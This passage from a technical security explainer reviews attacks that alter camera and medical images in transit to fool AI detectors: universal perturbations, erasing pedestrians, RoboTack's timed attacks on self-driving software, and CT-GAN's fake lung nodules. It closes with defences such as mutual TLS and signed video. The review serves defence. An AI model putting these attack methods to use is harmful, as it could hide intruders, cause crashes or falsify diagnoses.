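| Classifier only | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Encoder only | 38.2% | 58.6% |
| Neither | 37.6% | 58.1% |

The attackers' success depended heavily on whether they knew the classifier and almost not at all on whether they knew the encoder. Wang and colleagues' best-known result, a success rate above 95% on both sets of pictures, holds in this table only for attackers who knew the classifier. The others had to train a substitute classifier and hope that pictures that fooled it would also fool the real one. Attackers who knew neither component and aimed for the hardest target answers succeeded only 16% of the time with digits and 25% with photographs. Attackers who would accept any wrong answer generally did better.

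Even the attackers who didn't know the encoder's internals had to run their own pictures through it and see the output. Wang and colleagues consider this feasible because they assume an insider. The yard's gate has no such encoder, so the interceptor would supply both halves and only the detector would be unknown. If the recorder runs a detector that anyone can download, the interceptor may know the detector too. Staff should therefore plan for the better-informed attacker unless they know the model is private.

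The trained decoder took 0.2 milliseconds per digit and 0.35 per photograph on a desktop graphics card. The fast gradient sign method took almost two seconds, hence the claim that the new attack is about 10,000 times faster. However, the same one-step method added less than 10 milliseconds to each frame on Nguyen and colleagues' robot. The two-second figure is therefore probably due to how Wang and colleagues' test software ran the method, and the real speed advantage is likely to be much smaller. The advantage is greater over attacks that refine each picture many times, one of which took about a minute per picture.

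Surveillance frames are also much larger than these pictures. A 1080p colour frame has 6.2 million values, about 2,000 times the 3,072 in a CIFAR10 photograph. If the time needed to alter a picture grew in proportion, each frame would take 0.7 seconds, ten times what the gate camera allows. The true time might be much shorter, because a graphics card handles many pixels at once and an interceptor could alter only part of the frame. The rebuilt colour photographs were also blurry, and the changes were on average 30 times as large as those of the slow method, so a guard who sees the same gate every night might notice.

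Wang and colleagues also considered the attack against a cloud service. They concluded that altering the pictures on the way to the server would be difficult because the service encrypts them. Their attacker instead plants the malicious network on the customer's machine, for instance in a doctored copy of the upload software. TLS would then deliver the altered pictures intact, as it would from a compromised recorder in the yard.

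### Adding the same pattern to every frame

A universal perturbation avoids most of this work, because the interceptor can prepare the pattern beforehand.

Researchers demonstrated this in 2022 with a small computer connected between a USB camera and the machine running an object detector. The device received the camera's frames, added the pattern and passed them on, appearing to the machine as an ordinary camera. The researchers didn't have to break into the detector's computer, but they did need full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLO, to prepare the pattern. They went through a set of sample frames many times, adjusting the pattern at each frame to make the detector report more objects, with smaller adjustments over time.

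The main test used recorded video from seven maps in a driving simulator, with the pattern prepared on one of them. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 8. The detector then reported an average of 346 objects per frame on the map used for preparation and between 25 and 100 on the other six. On every map, at most 11% of the detector's original boxes remained unchanged.

The drop between maps shows that a universal perturbation still depends partly on the scene. This limits an attacker whose target moves around, such as a car, but a fixed camera always films the same scene. The yard's interceptor could record the gate for a week and prepare a pattern for exactly that view. But the pattern would still have to work after video compression, which the simulator test didn't include, so the test's results are a poor guide to attacks on a network camera.

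The researchers also tried computing a perturbation for each frame. They processed about 12 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, slightly more than the 10 frames a second in a common driving dataset. Neighbouring frames are similar, so an attacker can start from the last frame's perturbation and improve it by one step. This removes much of the difficulty of attacking a picture that keeps changing.

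#### Why mean average precision hides the type of error

Developers usually measure a detector by its *mean average precision*. To calculate it, they sort the detector's boxes by confidence and, at each point down the list, note the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision summarises the precision across all levels of recall, and mean average precision is its mean over all types of object.

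Two attacks can produce almost the same average precision but have different consequences. When four people are at the yard's gate, an attack that makes all of them vanish gives the detector a score of 0. An attack that invents 300 people with higher confidence than the four real ones gives it about 1%, because the detector still finds everyone but only 4 of its 304 boxes are correct. The first attack lets thieves in unseen, while the second floods the guard with false alarms.

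The score also mixes the attack's effect with mistakes the detector would have made anyway. The researchers therefore compared the detector's output before and after the attack, using three measures: the average change in confidence, the number of boxes, and the share of boxes that stayed the same. By these measures, their main test succeeded in making the detector report objects that weren't there. Reversing the method can remove boxes, but the figures for invented objects don't show how well that works. A supplier who claims that a detector resists attacks should say how many real people it missed and how many false ones it reported.

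### Erasing a person from the video

An interceptor can also remove the person from the picture. Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, using video from fixed cameras at a road junction. Their program finds each pedestrian with an ordinary detector, then searches earlier frames for the latest one in which that part of the picture was empty. It copies the empty patch over the pedestrian and blends the edges. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model, because the pedestrian is no longer in the picture it receives.

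The main test used YOLO26, a current detector. At 1,280 by 720 pixels, the attack removed 98% of the detections and left no detectable pedestrian in 94% of the attacked frames. At 1080p, 89% of frames had no detectable pedestrian. Rates were lower with Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector, at 71 to 75%. This was partly because Faster R-CNN had misclassified bits of background as pedestrians. The program replaced those areas with the same background, so the detector made the same error.

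Three publicly available tools for detecting doctored images did about as well as random guessing. They judge each image separately, so a tool that compared successive frames might do better. Hasan and colleagues also expect better results from tools trained on this kind of forgery.

The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. It used 191 frames taken two seconds apart, so it couldn't show whether the patches would flicker in continuous video. The same detector appears to have found the pedestrians and scored the result, whereas a real interceptor's detector might miss people the victim's detector finds. The researchers left out frames for which the program had no empty patch to copy. All the video was shot in daytime, but the yard's alarms matter most at night, when a thief's torch could light ground outside the replaced patch.

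The program ran at close to the speed the yard's interceptor would need, taking 74 to 172 milliseconds per frame (roughly 6 to 13 frames a second) on a data-centre graphics processor. That didn't include recompressing the altered video. Finding people in one frame while repairing the previous one would raise the rate, but would add a short delay that a guard probably wouldn't notice. The need for such a powerful processor is a bigger problem for someone working out of a fence cabinet.

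Replaying old footage is still easier than erasure. In the earlier ranking, replay from the cabinet had a risk of 4.5 for thieves who need only one camera. If erasure has a feasibility of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.8, its risk is 1.6. If the yard then installs software that recognises repeated footage, and this cuts the success rate of replay from 0.9 to 0.3, the risk from replay falls to 1.5, slightly below that of erasure. These numbers are again illustrative guesses, but they show why a check for repeated footage is less useful than it looks. Signing each frame together with its time would stop both attacks at the cable.

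An erased thief is missing from both the live picture and the recording, unlike a thief hidden by a perturbation. The clock, the weather and the passing lorries still appear correctly.

### Newer models and other ways in

Recent attacks on more advanced systems mostly make stronger assumptions about the attacker. *See No Evil* (2025) targets trackers that follow an object described in words, such as "the man in the red coat", to make them lose the object or confuse it with another. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the tracking model and, in the version that disturbs the camera from outside, also has a mathematical model of how the sensor responds. An interceptor at the gate is unlikely to have either unless the yard uses a public model and a well-studied camera.

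*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulates electromagnetic interference on the short connection between the sensor and processor inside a camera. The interference corrupts horizontal stripes of the picture, and the attack searches for the most harmful stripe positions and widths. This link matters to a defender because the picture crosses it before a network camera can encrypt or sign anything. The simulation does not show how precisely someone could place such stripes from outside a closed housing.

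There is less evidence for models that answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) describes an attack on video detection that needs no access to the model and includes examples with Google's Gemini 2.0, which is now an old model. The attack uses the alpha channel, the part of a video file that stores transparency. The paper also notes that video is much harder to attack than single pictures, because the result has to stay consistent over time and affect the right part of the frame. Surveillance cameras don't normally record transparency, so the yard's cloud service could reject clips that contain it.

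### RoboTack: choosing the moment to attack

A wrong answer from a model does harm only if something acts on it. Self-driving cars track objects over many frames and combine several sensors, so one bad frame usually makes no difference. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attacks hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time but did not change how a complete driving system behaved.

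In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020), Jha, Cui and colleagues built an attack called RoboTack to get around this. They tested it in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The simulated car had two cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser.

Apollo follows each object with a *Kalman filter*, a program that predicts where the object will be next and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. The filter is designed for random detection errors, which average out over time. RoboTack pushes the detected box in the same direction frame after frame. Each push is within the detector's normal error, but together they don't average out, so the filter's estimate gradually shifts to the false position.

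RoboTack first picks the object closest to the car and a suitable deception. It can make a vehicle ahead seem to leave the lane, make something beside the road seem to enter it, or make an object disappear. It then estimates the car's safety margin,

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}}-d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop comfortably. A car with 30 metres of clear road that needs 22 metres to stop has a margin of 8 metres. A small neural network predicts what the margin would be after a given number of altered frames. RoboTack attacks only if the predicted margin is small enough, and for no longer than necessary.

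Jha and colleagues give the following results for five driving scenarios. They didn't count accidents for the two deceptions that make an object seem to enter the lane, because there was nothing in the lane to hit.

| Scenario | Deception | Median frames altered | Emergency braking | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | Car disappears | 48 | 54 of 101 runs | 32 of 101 |
| Following a car | Car seems to leave the lane | 65 | 69 of 185 | 32 of 185 |
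| Pedestrian crossing the road | Pedestrian disappears | 14 | 136 of 144 | 119 of 144 |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | Pedestrian seems to leave the lane | 32 | 135 of 138 | 116 of 138 |
| Parked car | Car seems to enter the lane | 48 | 140 of 148 | Not counted |
| Pedestrian beside the lane | Pedestrian seems to enter the lane | 24 | 106 of 135 | Not counted |
| Mixed traffic | Random object, deception and timing | Random, 15 to 85 | 3 of 131 | 0 of 131 |

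In total, RoboTack forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs (75%) and caused accidents in 299 of 568 (53%). An "accident" here means a safety margin below 4 metres, because the simulator stopped at shorter distances. Some of these runs might have ended in a near miss.

The random attacks are a weak comparison, since they often picked an object that didn't matter. Jha and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with the same scenarios and deceptions but a random start and duration. It produced emergency braking in 230 of 851 runs and accidents in 29 of 568. Good timing therefore multiplied accidents by ten and emergency braking by almost three, without any larger change to the pictures. (The two sets of 851 runs and the 131 random ones make 1,833, which the paper rounds to about 2,000.)

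Timing matters so much because a car with plenty of room can recover when the object reappears, but one that needs to brake almost immediately can't. Hiding a pedestrian took a median of 14 frames, which is less than a second at the simulated camera's 15 frames per second.

The same reasoning applies at the yard. A thief may need only ten seconds to get through the gate. A detector that fails for those ten seconds in an eight-hour night has still worked 99.97% of the time, so a high average detection rate doesn't show that the yard is protected. Staff should test whether the system raises an alarm when detection fails briefly while someone is coming through the gate.

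A second sensor, lidar, helped only where it worked well. For the two deceptions that could end in an accident, taken together, RoboTack succeeded in 83% of runs with pedestrians and 22% of runs with vehicles. Jha and colleagues explain that the lidar recognised vehicles from further away than pedestrians, so it could better counter the false pictures. Their summary gives 84% and 32%, which are the rates for the more successful deception in each group.

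#### How far to trust the result

These percentages depend on several assumptions. Apollo supports radar, but the simulator couldn't supply it at the time, so the car lacked a sensor that might have detected the missing vehicle. The network that chose the attack's timing was also trained on simulations of the same driving software. Its predictions would be less accurate on a different system, and the researchers found that the attack succeeded less often as prediction errors grew.

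The attacker has access to the source code and the live camera feed. Access to the code is realistic here because Apollo's code is public. To support access to the feed, Jha and colleagues cite a 2018 demonstration in which the security company Argus hijacked a car camera that sent its pictures over Ethernet without encryption or signatures. This is good evidence that such unprotected links have existed, but RoboTack altered the pictures in software, and the experiments involved no physical cable.

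The claim that RoboTack is hard to notice has less support than the accident figures. The researchers showed that its changes were within the object detector's normal range of errors, but they didn't test it against a working intrusion detector. They say they "intentionally and explicitly skirt the problem of defining the threat model", so the 53% figure applies only once a well-informed intruder controls the camera link. RoboTack is most useful as evidence that small, brief changes can be dangerous, and that carmakers should authenticate the camera link as well as the brake commands, which the researchers assumed were already protected.

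Related work has since tested selective attacks on a real machine. Tennessee Tech's *Cyber Attack to Machine Learning Model* describes a 2023 program that monitors how well it can fool the model and attacks only when it is likely to succeed. The team tested it in simulations and on a small drone in an office, which is an easier setting than a road, and reports that it altered the pictures in real time.

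An interceptor who can reach the model's output can alter it directly, which is even simpler. When Nguyen and colleagues altered the steering point after the robot's network had calculated it, the average deviation was 0.72, compared with 0.34 when they replaced the camera picture with an artificial one. The effect of altering the output varied so much between runs that the average is unreliable, but the method added only 2% to the processing time and needs no knowledge of the model. For the gate camera, this means protecting the recorder's detection messages as well as the video.

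### False video in a real fraud

These experiments took place in laboratories and simulators. Hasan et al., Nguyen et al. and Jha et al. cite no crime in which someone altered live video to fool a detector. MITRE ATLAS does list a fraud that used false video against a different kind of model. According to the catalogue, two people in China got past the face-recognition check on a local government's tax system. They turned photographs of other people into moving video and fed it to the check through software that replaced a phone's camera. They could then act under those people's identities and issue false invoices.

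The case is evidence that false video has passed a face check in real use and that criminals have profited from it. One successful fraud doesn't show how often such video gets through, or whether current checks would accept it. The fraud also involved no adversarial perturbation. The fraudsters needed video that looked like the right person, and the model worked as designed when it recognised the face.

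They also had a much easier way in than the interceptor at the gate. A remote identity check relies on the person's own camera, so a fraudster can replace the video without breaking into anything. Encrypting the connection to the server doesn't help, because the video is already false when the phone encrypts it. The yard could face the same problem if its cloud provider let staff reset a forgotten password with a video of their face. A thief with a few photographs of the manager might then get into the account that controls all 200 cameras.

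## Judging the risk in chains with several machines: hospital imaging and split neural networks

The gate camera had one cable and one model behind it, but many chains are longer. In a hospital, a scan may pass through the scanner's control computer, a central archive, a web viewer and a radiologist's computer before anyone makes a diagnosis, and an AI may analyse it along the way.

Each machine added to a chain adds another link where an attacker could intercept the picture, and another place where software decodes, stores or forwards it. A chain of two machines has three places to attack, counting the link between them, and a chain of four has seven. If an intruder has a 1% chance each year of getting into each place, independently of the rest, the yearly chance of getting into at least one is 3.0% for the short chain and 6.8% for the long one. In practice the chances aren't independent,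 because one stolen administrator's password may open several machines.

### Data in motion and at rest

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) divides the images an attacker could change into two groups. *Data at rest* means stored files, such as scans in the archive, on a radiologist's computer or on a DVD that a patient carries to another hospital. *Data in motion* means files crossing the network or loaded into a program's memory, for instance to be shown on screen. A doctored viewing program can therefore alter a scan in memory even if TLS delivered it intact.

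An attacker has more time to alter stored data than live data. An interceptor on the gate camera's cable has 67 milliseconds per frame and one attempt at each. A file in an archive may sit for hours before anyone reads it, so an intruder can alter it, look at the result and try again. The same is true of last night's video on the yard's recorder.

As with the yard's recorder, an intruder in the archive server can alter every scan, while one in a single radiologist's computer can alter only the scans read there. The archive is also hard to isolate. In the typical layout Mirsky and colleagues describe, doctors in other departments fetch scans from it, and the assistant who books appointments uses a computer connected to both the imaging network and outside email.

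### A penetration test on a hospital scanner

Mirsky and colleagues tested one of these links in a working radiology department, with the hospital's permission. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then connected a small computer between the imaging network and the workstation of a CT scanner, which combines X-ray slices into a three-dimensional picture. They hid the computer under a floor panel. The installation took 30 seconds, and afterwards they could control the device over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

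They then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner's workstation sent the scan over the network twice, once in clear text to an internal web viewer and once over TLS to the archive. The interceptor could read the second copy too, because the data inside the TLS connection was not encrypted.

The paper doesn't explain why. The hospital may have used one of the TLS 1.2 settings that check data for changes without encrypting it. In that case, an interceptor could read the archive's copy but couldn't alter it unnoticed. The web viewer's copy had no such protection, but an attacker who changed only that copy would leave two different versions of the scan, which a hospital could discover by comparing them.

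Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff, which another system was sending unencrypted. An intruder on one link can therefore quickly get logins for other machines, and may no longer need to alter data in transit.

The test covered only one hospital, so the supplier's reply is better evidence of how common unencrypted traffic is. The company, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its hospitals didn't encrypt traffic inside their imaging networks because "it is not common practice", and that some systems couldn't. Old scanners and databases often don't support encryption. Some hospitals also assumed that a network without a direct internet connection didn't need it, but an attacker can still intercept the traffic with a device placed under the floor.

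### Altered scans in front of radiologists and an AI

The other half of the study examined whether anyone would notice an altered scan. CT-GAN, the program that makes the alterations, uses *generative adversarial networks*. Each is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to produce false images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

The program chooses a spot in the lungs, cuts out a small cube and blanks its centre. It fills the gap using one of two networks, one that generates a cancerous-looking nodule and one that generates healthy-looking tissue. It then adds noise to match the scanner's and pastes the cube back. The cube has about 33,000 points, roughly 0.02% of the 157 million that a full lung scan can have. The researchers trained both networks on a free collection of 888 scans, and training each network took 26 hours on one graphics card.

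Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Thirty scans had fake cancers added, 30 had real cancers removed, and 20 were untouched. A lung-cancer model that had won a \$1 million competition in 2017 analyzed the same scans. On the untouched scans, the radiologists and the model raised no false alarms and each missed at most one patient with cancer, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the results.

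| Reader | Added cancer: reported as cancer | Removed cancer: reported as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| AI | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Total | 119 of 120 (99.2%) | 107 of 120 (89.2%) |

These are the paper's own counts by patient. Its results section gives the same 99.2% for added cancers but 95.8% for removed ones, which matches neither the count by patient nor the 94.7% from counting nodules. The AI still reported cancer in four of the 30 patients whose cancers had been removed, as did the most experienced radiologist, so the counts don't support the section's statement that the AI was "fooled completely".

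The 95.8% figure equals 115 of 120, which is the result if the radiologists missed 85 of 90 removals and the AI missed all 30. Missing 85 of 90 fits the 94% in the paper's introduction. The 95.8% therefore probably includes an AI score that the detailed counts contradict. The attack worked very well by either count, but a hospital shouldn't cite this study as proof that the AI never caught a removal.

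In a second trial, the researchers told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the alterations in 20 more scans, five of each kind. The results section says the attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers and 90% for removed ones, but the introduction gives 60% and 87%. The difference again seems to come from including the AI's readings in the higher figures. For added cancers, 9 of 15 readings by radiologists is 60%, and adding five out of five for the AI makes 14 of 20, or 70%. The removals work out the same way. Because a warning doesn't change how a trained model reads scans, the lower figures are probably the better measure of its effect on radiologists.

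With only 15 readings of each kind, a single reading changes the rate by almost 7 percentage points. The fall for added cancers is large enough to take seriously, but the fall for removed cancers could easily be chance. The warned radiologists mistook some real findings for fakes and had low confidence, so Mirsky and colleagues doubt that radiologists would report most alterations.

The researchers also tried a cruder method, pasting saved cancers into healthy scans, which did much worse. One radiologist identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten real cancers fake. This radiologist already knew about the attack, so the result should be compared with CT-GAN's results after the warning, not with its 99.2%.

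An attacker using CT-GAN does not need to know anything about the hospital's AI, because CT-GAN changes what the scan shows, like the program that erased pedestrians from traffic video. A radiologist looks at every scan, so the attacker has to deceive a person as well as a model, and a subtle perturbation would not deceive the radiologist. The suggested motives, from insurance fraud to removing a political candidate, are hypothetical. The trials used scans from the research collection, altered beforehand. They show that altered scans can deceive readers, and the penetration test shows that an interceptor could reach scans on their way to the archive.

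### Hospital image networks in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals exchange scans using DICOM, a standard that defines the file format and how machines send the files. It has supported TLS encryption since 1999, but according to DICOM's *Security*, the hospital and the supplier decide whether to use it.

In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) searched the whole IPv4 internet for DICOM services in January 2026. They found 3,979 that used no encryption and accepted connections from strangers. Of these, 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. Repeat scans in April and May found no sign of maintenance on about half of the services, and warning the owners led to only modest improvement.

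This count is more reliable than most because Yaben and colleagues removed false matches, including decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, which cut the apparent number by 39%. For ethical reasons, they tested only whether each service answered and didn't try to fetch or store a scan. An open service would typically accept DICOM's command for storing files, but they didn't test how many of the 3,979 would.

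TrendAI's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* reports a similar total of 3,627 servers, taken from a commercial index of internet devices in November and December 2025. Only five of them used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM. TrendAI, which sells security products to hospitals, acknowledges that others may encrypt on a different port. Almost a third of all the servers were in the cloud, where a single wrong setting can open a server to the internet.

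In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers with a quick search of the same index. The methods differ too much for us to conclude that exposure has doubled, but there is no sign that it has disappeared.

All these counts cover servers that anyone on the internet can reach. The link in the penetration test was inside a hospital, where no internet scan could have found it. Evidence about internal traffic is thinner. According to DICOM, it is "quite common between sites" to send unencrypted medical scans through a virtual private network, which encrypts everything between two points. An interceptor between the scanner and the first of those points could still read them. In a survey of more than 300 healthcare IT leaders, reported in AuntMinnie's *Survey*, only 20% of organisations were confident that their network could contain an intrusion. The survey came from a company that sells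 networks, so the figure is a rough indication.

There is also little evidence that anyone has used this access to change scans. Yaben and colleagues ran decoy servers for 324 days, and most visitors who checked that a decoy was working went no further. Skilled attackers may have recognised the decoys and left, so this isn't strong reassurance.

Comparing a scan with blood tests is a useful check for a false scan only if an intruder can't alter both from the same place. Blood test results often travel in a different format from scans, HL7, which has had similar weaknesses. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a 2018 demonstration in which researchers intercepted, read and changed HL7 messages travelling between two hospital systems.

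### Split neural networks

In a hospital chain, each machine passes on a picture, but some newer chains divide the model itself between machines. In *split computing*, a device runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the resulting latent representation to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The server then returns the answer to the device, as *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) explains. The device does less work than if it ran the whole model. Designers can also make the latent representation much smaller than the picture by adding a narrow layer, or *bottleneck*, just before the split.

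If the yard replaced its cameras with ones that worked this way, the cloud would receive lists of numbers instead of clips, so a guard could no longer watch what had happened.

*What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs the original picture from an intercepted latent representation, so sending only the representation does not necessarily keep the picture secret. The attacker does not need to know the model's internals, but must be able to submit pictures and see the resulting representations. Training the attack takes fewer than 4,096 pairs of pictures and representations.

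#### Perturbing the latent representation

An interceptor between the two halves can change the numbers as well as read them. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, studied this case. Write $g$ for the part of the network on the device and $f$ for the part on the server, so that $g(x)$ is the latent representation of picture $x$. The server calculates a score $f_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and chooses the highest. If the correct answer is $y$, the interceptor wants a change $\delta$ for which

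$$\arg\max_k f_k\big(g(x)+\delta\big)\neq y,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\sigma.$$

The limit $\sigma$ caps the size of the change, which is the largest change to any one number when $p=\infty$ and the overall length of the change when $p=2$. An attack on the picture has the same form but uses $f(g(x+\delta))$, so the change passes through the device's layers first.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the latent representation is harder to attack than the picture. They use *mutual information*, written $I(Y;T)$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here $Y$ is the correct answer and $T$ is the latent representation. Processing a picture can discard information about the answer but can't create any, so

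$$I(Y;X)\ge I(Y;T)\ge I(Y;\hat Y),$$

where $X$ is the picture and $\hat Y$ is the model's answer. *Information-bottleneck theory*, on which the argument is based, treats a good layer as one that discards as much of the picture as possible while keeping what it reveals about the answer.

An example shows the central step. Say the original picture carries 1 bit of information about whether a person is at the gate. An attack on the picture leaves 0.8 bits in the altered picture, and the device's layers then lose another 0.3, so 0.5 bits reach the server. If an attack on the latent representation causes the same loss of 0.3 between picture and representation, it starts from the full 1 bit and leaves 0.7. In general, for equal distortion in this sense,

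$$I(Y;T')\le I(Y;T_{\text{adv}}),$$

where $T'$ is the representation of an altered picture and $T_{\text{adv}}$ is a representation altered directly. The same reasoning applies between layers, so a later split should be harder to attack than an earlier one.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues attacked image classifiers with 1,000 photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly. The table gives success rates for projected gradient descent, the many-step attack that requires full knowledge of the model. Both classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet152, have five blocks of layers. The maximum size of the change to each photograph is $\epsilon$.

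| What the attacker alters | VGG16, $\epsilon=0.003$ | VGG16, $\epsilon=0.015$ | ResNet152, $\epsilon=0.003$ | ResNet152, $\epsilon=0.015$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 98.8% | 99.9% | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Output of first block | 50.3% | 98.5% | 65.5% | 99.1% |
| Output of third block | 22.3% | 93.5% | 43.1% | 98.5% |
| Output of last block | 6.5% | 35.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% |

The latent representation was much harder to attack with small changes. When the attacker could make changes five times as large, an early or middle split lost almost all of this advantage. Only a split at the last block still offered substantial protection, but the device then runs nearly all of the network's feature-extracting part, which defeats much of the purpose of splitting the network.

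Attackers who could see only the model's scores did worse. At the larger limit, one such attack on ResNet152 succeeded 95% of the time on pictures, 69% on the output of the first block and 22% on the output of the third. The attack needs repeated queries and access to the scores, which the yard's interceptor wouldn't have.

A narrower bottleneck also helped, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues express the trade-off as

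$$I(Y;T_{\text{adv}})=I^*(Y;T)-O\!\left(\frac{|T|\,|Y|}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The first term is the information that an ideal version of the network would retain. The second grows with the number of values the representation and the answer can take, and shrinks with the number of training examples $n$. Shrinking the representation reduces the second term, but eventually it reduces the first too. With a 12-channel bottleneck, ResNet152's accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 77.5%, and attacks succeeded less often. With three channels, accuracy fell to 70.0% and most attacks succeeded more often again.

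#### Why the comparison may overstate the protection

The theory compares attacks that cause the same loss of information, but the experiments compare changes of the same numerical size. Pixels have a fixed range, whereas the numbers in a latent representation have no natural scale. A designer could multiply them all by ten before sending and have the server divide them by ten. The model would give the same answers, but the division would also shrink an attacker's change to a tenth of its size. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from the scale of the numbers.

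An interceptor also has less reason to keep the change small, since nobody looks at a latent representation. Zhang and colleagues defend the limit on the change's size as a standard starting point for measuring robustness, which is reasonable for research. At the yard, an interceptor could record the numbers that a camera sends for an empty gate and replay them when the thieves arrive. This would need no gradients, and the server would receive a normal representation.

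The yard should therefore protect a latent representation in transit as carefully as it protects video. It should also keep some ordinary video, since a guard can't check an alert against a list of numbers.

### Whether an alteration survives later processing

A perturbation must still be effective when it reaches the model, but in a long chain, several programs may sharpen, smooth, compress or shrink the picture first.

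Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, tested how the camera's image signal processor affects an attack. They added perturbations to raw sensor data, ran the data through four different processors, two of them commercial chips, and gave the resulting images to the same classifier. A perturbation designed for one chip made the classifier give the chosen wrong answer 93.5% of the time when that chip processed the data. When the other chip processed it, the perturbation caused an error of any kind only 28.4% of the time. One chip suppressed part of a pattern in dark areas of the picture, while the others preserved it.

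The researchers also exploited these differences by designing perturbations that worked at least 92% of the time behind one processor and caused errors less than 5% of the time behind any other. The yard therefore can't assume that a test on one camera model applies to the rest, even if all of them feed the same AI.

Processing can also make an attack stronger. Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier that its makers had trained to resist pixel changes of up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They displayed a picture altered within that limit on a monitor and photographed it. The lens and processor amplified the pattern beyond 16 before it reached the classifier, and up to 58.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 26.6% that the makers had reported. The classifier's training covered only changes measured at its own input, so a buyer should ask where in the chain a supplier measured robustness.

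Filtering has a similarly mixed effect. In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) put smoothing filters, which replace each pixel with an average over its neighbourhood, in front of a traffic-sign classifier. The filters stopped three common attacks from making the classifier confuse signs, but the attacks still reduced its confidence. Averaging over more neighbouring pixels helped until, at around 32, it began to blur the signs themselves.

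The researchers then included the filter in the attacker's calculations, and the attacks worked again with slightly lower confidence. This may be because changes in the same direction survive averaging. If nine neighbouring pixels each move up or down by 2 at random, their average typically moves by only about 0.7, but if the attacker moves all nine in the same direction, the average moves by 2. The experiment covered one classifier and five pairs of signs, so it doesn't show how often this would work elsewhere, but it suggests that a filter offers little protection once the attacker knows about it.

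The risk also depends on where in the chain the attacker acts. A filter or image processor affects only changes made before it. An attacker who intercepts traffic on the yard's network acts after the camera's processor, so the processor can't weaken the perturbation, though later compression and resizing might. Someone who controls the program that feeds the model can add a perturbation after all of these stages.

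Alterations that change a picture's content are much less fragile. CT-GAN's false nodules averaged 14 millimetres across, and a filter strong enough to remove them would also remove real ones.

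## Protecting pictures in transit: encryption, signatures and where each stops helping

Filters and compression sometimes weaken a perturbation by accident, but they do nothing against replayed footage or an erased person. The yard can prevent such changes more reliably by controlling who can alter the data in transit. Staff should first make each device prove its identity, then encrypt the connection, and finally add signatures to the video itself. People can still check these signatures after the connection has closed.

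### Checking who is at the other end

Encryption alone doesn't keep an interceptor out. If a camera and recorder agree on secret keys but neither checks the other's certificate, a device in the fence cabinet between them can pose as each to the other. It then has the keys to both encrypted connections, so it can decrypt the camera's video, alter it, and encrypt it again for the recorder.

A certificate check prevents an interceptor from posing as the recorder. The camera checks that an authority it trusts has signed the recorder's certificate, and that the certificate names the right recorder and hasn't expired. The recorder must also prove that it holds the matching private key. An interceptor can copy the certificate, which isn't secret, but can't give that proof without the key.

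If only the camera checks certificates, thieves can't collect its video by posing as the recorder, but they can still connect to the recorder as a false camera and send it video of an empty yard to hide a theft. The recorder therefore has to check the camera's certificate too. A password gives weaker protection, particularly if all 200 cameras share one.

Many cameras come with a self-signed certificate, and anyone can make one with a camera's name on it. The yard can run its own certificate authority, a program that issues a certificate to each camera. Or staff can store each camera's public key in the recorder during installation and have the recorder reject any other key. Staff who get used to clicking past certificate warnings would also accept an interceptor's certificate.

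### Where the encryption ends

Once both devices have checked each other's identity, TLS protects the order of the video as well as its content. Each piece of data has a number that is included in its check value, so an interceptor can't repeat, swap or remove pieces without the receiver noticing. Each connection also uses new keys, so an interceptor can't record encrypted video from one connection and replay it in a later one.

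This protection ends at the recorder for video from the yard's cameras, and often at a *load balancer* for clips going to the cloud. A load balancer accepts incoming connections and shares the work among many servers. Depending on the provider's settings, it passes the clip on over a new encrypted connection or without encryption. A gateway that collects video from older cameras also has to decrypt any video it converts. Someone who controls any of these machines can alter a clip.

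An ordinary cloud model can only analyse decrypted pictures, so a service that uses one can't be end-to-end encrypted in the strict sense, though some suppliers describe theirs that way. Asking a supplier which machines hold the keys is more useful than relying on that description.

### Signing the video inside the camera

A signature made in the camera can reveal changes made in the recorder. Axis, a camera maker that started an open-source project for signed video in 2021, says most video management systems add signing information only when they receive the video. Someone could have altered it before then.

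The *Media Signing Specification* (2026) sets out a common method for signing video. It comes from ONVIF, an industry body whose standards let one maker's recorder work with another's cameras. The method handles video in *groups of pictures*, each made up of one complete picture and the frames that build on it. A yard camera that runs at 15 frames a second and sends one complete picture every second produces groups of 15 frames.

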